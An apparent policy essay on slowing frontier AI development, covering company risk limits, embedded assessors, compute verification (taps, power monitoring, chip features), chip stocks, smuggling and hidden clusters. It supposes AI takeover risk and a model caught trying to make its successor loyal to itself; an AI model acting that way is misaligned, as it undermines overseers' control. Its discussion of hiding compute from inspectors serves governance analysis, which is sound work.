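The AI Futures Project proposes limiting the risk from all of a company's activities, including internal research, not just from individual models. The government would require several outside organizations to assess each company, with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's activities over a coming period lead to a catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and each company's average would have to stay below a maximum.

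The project gives an example of how strict the limit might be. Suppose that at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming the best experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Suppose also that the limit could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project calculates that with three frontier companies, each could incur a risk of roughly 1% per month.

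The project offers these numbers only as an example and describes itself as highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. They are illustrative judgments, not measurements. Still, working through them shows how such a limit would behave. If each of n companies has a risk p every month for m months, and the risks are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × m)

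Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so a total risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month. Cutting that monthly risk to 1% lowers the total to 42%, close to the project's figure.

However, a limit that slowed the companies down would make the dangerous period longer than 18 months. If they used their full allowance every month, the total risk would keep rising.

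| Length of the dangerous period | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly limit per company for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.9% |
| 24 months | 52% | 0.7% |
| 36 months | 66% | 0.5% |

*Illustration: three companies, with the same independent risk in every month.*

A regulator would therefore do better to set a budget for the whole period and derive the monthly limit from it. The limit can vary from month to month. The project expects the later stages to be more dangerous, so it would set the maximum above the average.

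A limit of 1% a month is still extremely high. The project compares it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Per hour, the AI limit is about 14,000 times higher, and the outcome would be far worse. Yet the project thinks companies might struggle to meet it, because each would need convincing plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

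Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit rewards specific precautions, which is a large advantage. If staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the best response is to withdraw that model at once, and only the risk limit gives the company a reason to do so. A risk limit also encourages safer but less efficient designs, and it adds more of the delay late in the process, when time is more useful. But it takes longer to set up than the other measures the project considers, and it may do little to encourage long-term alignment research, because that research does not reduce next month's risk.

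### Slow tests and pressure on assessors

Companies keep improving their models while outsiders test earlier ones. At the current doubling time, by the end of a two-month evaluation the company's newest model has a time horizon about 1.5 times that of the model under review. The usual solution is to monitor companies continuously. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would work inside each company, as supervisors sometimes do in banks, and examine the training process as well as finished models. A government could also keep new models out of use until the assessors finish, but then every slow review becomes a pause, and the company has more reason to rush the assessors. Adequate staffing would help, and IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

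The AI Futures Project expects companies to lobby the assessors to find low risks, and worries that a weak version of the assessment system could displace rules that are harder to game. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that began working inside the company in November. It also sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. These are sensible protections, but the assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation. A legal right of access would strengthen their position, because the company could not respond to a critical report by ending the arrangement.

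The government may also abuse its power to approve models. Risk estimates are subjective, so an administration could use them to punish a company it dislikes. That would be harder with a compute cap that applies equally to everyone. Just Security notes speculation that the government was using the Mythos order to single out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but they would make the approval system slower to start.

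### The gap between internal and public models

IFP warns that a large gap between internal and public models could give one company great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Restrictions on public models can widen the gap even if their release isn't delayed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits for AI researchers, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and harms humanity.

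The best reply is to make approval for internal use at least as strict as approval for public release. The AI Futures Project's older-models rule would go further and reverse the gap between internal and public models. Where internal use requires no approval, disclosure can at least show how wide that gap is. IFP recommends a federal law requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, which would extend something like California's internal-use reports to the whole country.

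### Delayed benefits

Every approval requirement delays some good uses of AI along with the bad ones. IFP's examples of these benefits include faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. Amodei, who still wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Approval requirements also hinder security work, because defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do.

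An approval requirement can reduce these drawbacks by treating users and uses separately. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, giving security teams a less restricted version of the model it sold to everyone else. A reviewer could also approve a model for medicine or network defense while still barring its use in AI research. Patients and network defenders would then benefit from the model sooner, but the company would have to enforce the ban on AI research inside its own laboratories, where outsiders can see the least.

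## How long verification takes to set up

A training cap, a limit on research compute, or a ban on using a new model for AI research achieves little if nobody outside the company can check what its researchers are running. Verification means checking that a company or country is following a rule without relying on its word. A government can start checking its own companies within months. Checking a rival country that is determined to cheat may take years, unless that country lets inspectors in.

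*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research institute RAND, is the most detailed survey of verification methods. It starts with what a developer declares. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the declared training run and has the properties the developer claims. They also have to account for all the chips in known data centers and make sure there are no hidden ones. A method that works well on declared training runs may be useless against undeclared compute, the chips that inspectors do not know about or cannot reach.

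Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) and three on hardware (network taps, sensors attached to existing chips, and security features inside the chips). Any one layer could be enough if it worked fully, and several together would cover for each other's weaknesses. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but it will probably be possible to circumvent the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

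| Method | What it observes | What it can establish | Time to first use | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Staff, models, internal records | Whether a company follows a rule in its known work | Weeks to months | The company, unless a law requires access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Any violation, if someone talks | Weeks to months | The government, and the other country for interviews there |
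| Intelligence agencies | Buildings, power use, chip sales, communications | Where large data centers are, and signs of secret projects | Already in use | Nobody in the other country |
| Foreign inspectors | Chips, and with wide access also staff and records | How many chips there are, and possibly what they are for | Weeks after a deal | Both governments |
| Network taps and sensors | Data traffic, electricity use | Whether chips are doing the declared work | About one to two years | Data center operators, and both governments in a treaty |
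| Security features in new chips | The computation itself | What each chip ran | More than two years | Chip makers, and both governments in a treaty |

*Rough estimates. Time for legislation or negotiation comes on top.*

### Checking companies at home

IFP thinks a government may be able to enforce limits on its own companies today, without new technology, by threatening legal action. With a suitable law, it could demand records, question employees under oath and prosecute executives who lie. To break the limits, a company would then need many people to risk prison for a faster training run.

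Anthropic has committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI already has some working inside the company. These evaluators can question staff when something in the records looks odd and learn a great deal about the work they know of, but they would find a hidden project only by luck. They also need figures to check, and Dean and Larsen propose compute disclosures that would supply them.

On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29.

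Having auditors in place three months after a promise would be fast. But they may start before there are standards to audit against, and under a voluntary accord they have little power over a company that shows them only what it chooses. They would help a slowdown mainly by already being in place if Congress later limited research compute.

Whistleblower channels could open just as quickly. Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are. If each of n participants independently reports it with probability p, then

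chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of exposing a secret project, a project of 300 people has a 95% chance of being exposed, but a project of 30 has only a 26% chance. A late start makes exposure less likely because, near the threshold, AI agents do much of the work that used to take people. A forbidden project then needs fewer people, and they are probably more loyal than average.

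Investigators can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective, partly because both have a long record in other fields. Baker and colleagues are less sure about interviews, since a well-prepared liar may go undetected. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could easily abuse them.

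Companies that rent out chips could do some of the checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the chip owner confirms the notice before providing the compute. The board considers this technically feasible. The system would catch less at companies that own their data centers, and developers could rent chips in countries that don't require this.

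China could check its own companies too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that over the past four years Chinese regulators have built a system that requires models to be registered and tested. But neither government would simply accept the other's results.

### Checking a rival country

International checks are harder to carry out than domestic ones because a government may help a company hide a training run from other countries, whereas a company that hides one from its own government risks prosecution.

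Intelligence agencies can monitor another country's compute without its permission. IFP wants American agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it, using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip sales. If governments make a deal before better verification tools are ready, IFP expects these agencies to play a large part in certifying that the other side is complying. They are probably better at finding a large data center than at telling what its chips are being used for. Baker and colleagues add that third parties would struggle to verify an agency's findings, so an accusation based on secret evidence may convince no one else.

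Inspectors can learn more if the other country admits them. Scher and Thiergart judged that visits to data centers could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. This would show where the declared chips are, but not what they are computing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much wider access through "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes. AI agents would search it for possible violations, and human inspectors would follow up.

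With that much access, inspectors could enforce rules that no measuring device can check. They could review the jobs using the most compute to see whether each one was capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or examine which skills a company's post-training data is meant to teach.

Skeptics doubt that any government would agree to inspections, because inspectors would see a company's most valuable secrets and perhaps military work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance even to modest checks, since facts as basic as a data center's location or capacity can reveal other sensitive information. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking, because employees change jobs and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. It also argues that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or a rogue AI would hurt both countries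 whichever one was responsible, so each has a reason to watch the other.

The argument from shared danger is stronger than the one about leaks. Better security might keep spies out, but inspectors with permission to read everything would do so every day. They would also go home knowing how to build the most capable models, and a slowdown is easier to maintain if fewer people know that. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for decades, but counting warheads reveals much less than reading source code. AI Frontiers suggests that export controls or sabotage could slow a country that refused inspection, but warns that sabotage could escalate into a broader conflict.

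A state might also accept inspectors but deceive them. The inspectors would depend on records that the company keeps, and there may be far too many for people to read. The agents in OpenAI's July accident alone posted more than 70,000 messages. Inspectors would need AI to do most of the reading, and the inspected company's own agents are a poor choice. IFP describes a trusted AI inspector that would examine secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. But this is one of several technologies that IFP considers immature.

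How much these problems matter depends on the rule. If all frontier training has to stop, inspectors with the access AI Frontiers describes would have a good chance of finding a violation. A rule that lets capabilities research use up to 15% of compute is harder to verify, because inspectors have to classify thousands of ambiguous jobs while the state they are inspecting helps to disguise them. AI Frontiers is right that a simple deal need not wait for new technology, but its claim that inspectors could robustly verify detailed limits is optimistic.

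### Talks between the United States and China

Any such inspection needs the consent of both governments, and neither has given it. When asked whether the United States would consider a pause if AI became too dangerous, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* cites the remark as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals would both benefit from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep it. The American public may be more willing to slow down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

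American analysts disagree about what to ask of China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whose view it also discusses, thinks the two governments could instead set up a mechanism for managing crises. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, hoped the September summit would begin to create more time for efforts to control AI.

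So far the results are closer to what Triolo had in mind. Axios reported that after the September summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

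These statements are too vague for an inspector to check. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that both countries would benefit from sharing advances in safety testing. Neither step limits anyone's AI, but officials and engineers who had already tested equipment together would have less to negotiate in a crisis.

### Devices for existing data centers

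Attaching devices to the chips could reduce how much access inspectors need. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with more access can also often make up for missing technology.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how a rival government could use one without reading a company's secrets. The company first declares what its chips are doing. The tap records when each message passes and computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which no one can feasibly reconstruct the contents. The government receives the fingerprints and some routing information, while the company keeps the messages. Later the government picks some of the fingerprints, and the company has to show that the matching messages fit what it declared. The company can monitor everything the tap sends out,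 in case the tap is a spying device.

Checking a small random sample of jobs can be enough to catch a large violation. If a violation involves n falsely declared jobs and the verifier checks each job with probability q, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Checking one job in a thousand would give a 99.3% chance of exposing a violation of 5,000 jobs. But this holds only if every check recognizes a false declaration, and to be confident of that, the verifier may have to rerun part of the job. Rerunning it requires a data center that both countries trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve.

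Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data center would add less than 0.01% to its cost, and taps on the much faster connections inside it about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data center, that is under $1 million for the outgoing cables and $20 million to $150 million for the internal connections. Suppliers already sell the optical parts in volume, and stock trading networks use similar taps. The short copper cables inside a rack are harder to tap, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturers could start making taps for them. Other uncertainties include whether splitting the light in a cable leaves the signal strong enough, and how well the whole system resists tampering. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on chips that only run inference.

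Governments could also restrict data traffic instead of recording it. Chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data, while the text going in and out of a chatbot takes up very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could serve customers but could not work together efficiently on a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code. But the method has probably become less useful since 2024, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

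A chip's electricity use also gives a clue to what it is doing, but Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify chip activity this way if a state was trying to disguise it. A more recent experiment is encouraging. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, during idling, inference and training. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idling and inference data, so that it would flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

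False alarms would be a problem in a large data center. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Investigators could handle fewer of them by responding only when alarms went off for many chips together, as should happen during a large training run. The monitor also has to learn from a genuine recording of permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the installation.

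The most ambitious retrofit is a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips that chip can work with. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version less than two years after serious work began, and could then start fitting it to existing chips. IFP reports that most of the promising verification technologies still have no working prototype.

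### Firmware, circuit boards and new chips

Changes to AI hardware take longer the closer they are to the silicon. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, is the quickest to change. Engineers can write new firmware in a month or two and install it on chips already running, but the machine's owner may be able to tamper with it.

Changing the circuit board around a chip takes at least a few months, and designers have to make the change before the factory builds the boards. One fairly simple change would be to add a small controller that takes a fingerprint of any weights sent to the chip. A chip that only serves customers would load the same few models repeatedly, so a constant stream of new fingerprints would suggest training. Changes to a board's memory take longer because memory is scarce.

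A change inside the chip takes more than two years because engineers have to redesign and test the circuits before production. Even if Nvidia agreed to a new security feature today, the first chips to include it would probably be its Feynman generation, due in 2028. Developers would then need time to install them.

Some chips already have features useful for verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the example of confidential computing, which lets a developer and an outside evaluator run a program they have both reviewed. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test questions, and each sees only the final result. The board warns that this protection probably won't withstand every attack by a state.

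Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method. The hard part is getting each country to trust that the chip's designers and manufacturers had not left a backdoor for the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether this is possible. Expert estimates for hardware that two rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

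New chips would also leave the old ones in place. If total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, chips made after the change would account for three quarters of all compute within a year. The remaining quarter would still be as large as the entire stock at the start of that year.

### How many people are working on it

IFP reports that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Interest in the subject is somewhat broader. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed sensors, cryptographic proofs, rerunning computations and other ways of checking AI systems.

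AI companies have started to contribute. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would help with declared inference, but they don't show what the company's other chips were doing.

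Researchers also lack hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server may cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. It wants the government and industry to form a consortium that would provide shared test equipment and build a fully verifiable data center.

IFP also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips. A team could win a prize by breaking the agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken it. This may be IFP's most useful proposal, because a treaty partner would have years to look for weaknesses in the equipment, and a laboratory test with a handful of prepared disguises can't show whether the equipment would withstand that.

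### Switching the chips off

Governments that wanted an international deal before these tools were ready could still verify one crudely. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that countries agreeing to pause training now would probably have to close data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. An idle data center is far easier to check than a busy one because it uses little electricity and gives off little heat, and inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without seeing any code or weights. IFP likewise expects that a reliable agreement today would require large-scale inspections or shutdowns, and warns that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

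A shutdown would also take AI away from the hospitals, businesses and security teams that use it. Governments could keep a few data centers open for essential services, with full-time inspectors in them, then reopen others as engineers installed verification devices. David therefore argues that a treaty would be less disruptive and more likely if the verification tools were closer to ready.

The first data centers to reopen would probably be allowed only to run approved models for customers. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, a plan called *AI 2040* recommends developing checks for inference first and for training later. Lui agrees that inference checks are worth developing but warns against relying on them alone. Checking that a training run stays within a cap is harder, but it would let some training continue. If only the inference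 checks were ready, governments could restart commercial services but would have to keep all training stopped or trust each other's reports of how much training they were doing.

A shutdown may also be the only international measure that can start soon enough if the early forecasts are right. Suppose the threshold is 12 months away. Two countries that wait a year for network taps before slowing development gain no time. If they instead switch off most of their chips after two months and keep them off for ten, they gain up to ten months, during which engineers can install the taps. The gain would be smaller if research continued on the remaining chips, and could disappear if one country had a large stock of chips that the other didn't know about.

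## Chips that already exist

No government keeps a full register of AI chips. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which reconstructs sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI warns in the notes to its *AI Chip Sales* database that most of its 90% ranges span about a factor of two. The figures are precise enough to judge what a slowdown could achieve, but not to catch a country that hides a few percent of its chips.

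### How many chips there are, and who has them

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The chips' combined computing power was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. Total capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that rate held through 2026, total capacity is now above 50 million H100-equivalents, and about three fifths of that capacity is less than a year old.

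The amount of new capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. It grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use.

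The leading AI developers use far fewer chips than the cloud companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to less than a third of the world's stock, so a limit on research at those five companies would leave most chips unrestricted. Many of the other chips rank advertisements or run ordinary cloud services, but a new developer could rent them.

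About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier dataset of more than 500 large clusters, had a similar split, with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

China's share is the hardest to estimate. The newsletter *Weekly* quotes New York Times figures that put Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. Adding a mid-range estimate for those brings the total to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

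### Why stopping production is not enough

A few governments could quickly stop most AI chip production. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

If chip production stopped, the installed chips would keep working. AI hardware generally lasts for several years, and Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Developers retire chips from frontier training because better ones become available, so without new chips they would probably keep the old ones for longer.

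In Gan's model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. If a production halt kept a company's compute flat from today instead of growing 2.6-fold a year, a threshold that was 12 months away would be about 15 months away. The actual delay would be shorter, because chips take weeks or months to install after delivery and capacity would keep rising for a while. A halt to American exports alone would not slow American companies, since most of the chips are already in the United States.

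### What export controls reveal about warning time

US controls on chip sales to China are the best evidence of how buyers and sellers respond when a government limits chip sales. The Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended the rules to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them, and later that year it partly relaxed the controls.

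Nvidia redesigned its products within months of each of the first two rules. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept the arithmetic just as fast. The resulting A800 was on sale before the end of 2022, and the H800, an H100 modified in a similar way, followed in early 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the second rule cut off both. The H20 followed in early 2024. It has about 15% of an H100's computing power, but Nvidia sold about 963,000 of them that year, which together have the computing power of about 144,000 H100s.

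Chinese companies also seem to have bought ahead of the April 2025 rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by then, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At the same conversion rate, that is about 1.5 million chips. Subtracting the 2024 sales leaves roughly half a million for the first few months of 2025, compared with 325,000 in the last quarter of 2024. Demand was rising anyway, so not all of the increase was stockpiling.

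Malaysia had a similar rush, importing $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). A US rule limiting chip exports to most countries, announced in January, was due to take effect on May 15, but Washington dropped it days before. An observer quoted by the journalist Anton Shilov thought buyers might be hurrying to beat the deadline, though Malaysian factories may also have been processing equipment for other countries.

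Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the roughly three months after the H20 ban.

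A few large cases make up most of the known diverted compute. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The allegations are largely unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI's estimate of the total also relies on a guess that about a quarter of the diverted compute is known, with a range of 10% to 80%.

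Customs records contain traces of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Companies can stockpile parts as well. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million processor dies from TSMC through front companies. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so Huawei had enough for about a million chips. These would equal about 770,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, more than the middle estimate for smuggled chips.

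The dies are useless without high-bandwidth memory, which is now Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 without foreign memory. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. A stockpile can therefore supply China during a year or two of controls but cannot replace foreign suppliers. A change in US export policy could matter much more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more compute than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

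An international slowdown would be easier to enforce than these controls in one respect, because the Chinese police would also be looking for hidden chips. Selling a smuggled chip is currently legal inside China, so nobody there has a duty to look for it. But a government would also have a stronger motive to cheat if it thought its hidden chips could produce a decisive lead. Four months' notice is long enough to move billions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a government that wanted to register chips would do better to freeze their movement on the day it announced the rule.

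### How many days a cluster needs

The danger of a hidden cluster depends on how long it would take to train a model, which is the size of the run divided by the cluster's speed.

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 1,000 chips it takes about 290 days.

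The same calculation explains a limit in MIRI's draft agreement, which would let people keep at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for any training run. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, which gives two years. Few people would wait that long for a model that better methods would probably have overtaken.

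| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations | MIRI's deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | Year 2 |

*Times at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. With 8-bit arithmetic, as in MIRI's tables, they are about 2.5 times shorter.*

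The inspection deadlines closely follow the time a cluster would need to finish a run of 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would reach all but the very largest sites before a cluster that started on the first day could finish such a run.

Better hardware shortens these times. Epoch AI counts one B200, a newer Nvidia chip, as about 2.5 H100s in its smuggling figures, so a standard server with eight B200s exceeds MIRI's limit. Raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that growth continues and training methods become three times as efficient each year, 1,000 of the newest chips could match today's 290-day run in about 60 days next year and 13 days the year after. A limit in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for more efficient training methods.

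### Finding the chips

Appendix D of the MIRI draft describes how governments could locate chips and move them to places where inspectors can watch them. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would mostly stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move them into shared, secured facilities.

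To find existing chips, governments would first require every owner of a cluster above the limit to report it. They would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Such comparisons can expose missing chips, as in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia's shipping and site records were enough to reveal a gap of 50,000 chips. Those records did not show where the chips had gone, and sales records become less reliable each time a chip changes hands through a front company.

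Large sites are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents using 170 megawatts. The estimate combines satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment with company disclosures and information about the chips. Colored streaks on the cooling fans in the images also show that one building is operating. But the estimate depends on knowing which chips are inside, and a government hiding a site would not disclose that.

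Inspectors can also look for hidden data centers by visiting sites that draw far more power than their declared purpose explains. Scher and colleagues would even check aluminum smelters and desalination plants, in case someone has secretly turned one into a data center. They consider buried power lines unlikely because digging the trenches would take a long time and be visible.

Neither method works on small sites. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, partly useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. As clusters shrink, power monitoring stops being useful before satellite images do. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so 100 chips need about 140 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

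Governments would have to find small domestic clusters through mandatory reporting, informers, undercover purchases and surveillance of the black market, including repair shops. They could also pay people to come forward. Under the draft, a government could buy the chips outright or offer owners subsidized electricity at a monitored site, and it could buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. Firmware updates that report a chip's location might help with private owners, but those owners can refuse them, and a state could probably defeat them.

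There are fewer options abroad, where undercover purchases would raise problems of sovereignty. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for foreign clusters of any size above the limit, which seems too optimistic for the smallest. A hundred chips fit in 13 servers, and two or three people could run them. If each person had a 1% chance of talking, the site would have at least a 97% chance of staying secret.

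The timetable is also demanding. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be monitored quickly because most are in relatively few large sites. But they assume that governments are tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training staff and preparing buildings for relocated chips before the agreement begins. A government without this preparation would probably miss the ten-day deadline, though it could still put guards at the largest data centers on the first day.

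### How much undeclared compute a slowdown can tolerate

No register will be complete, so governments have to decide how many missing chips they can accept. Suppose China declared all but 1% of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. If the missing 18,000 were in one place, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in 16 days, but they would draw about 25 megawatts, and satellites would have a good chance of finding them. If they were split among 180 sites, they would be much harder to find, but each site would need eight years to perform that many operations. Training one model across many sites is possible but less efficient, and it creates data traffic that intelligence agencies could look for.

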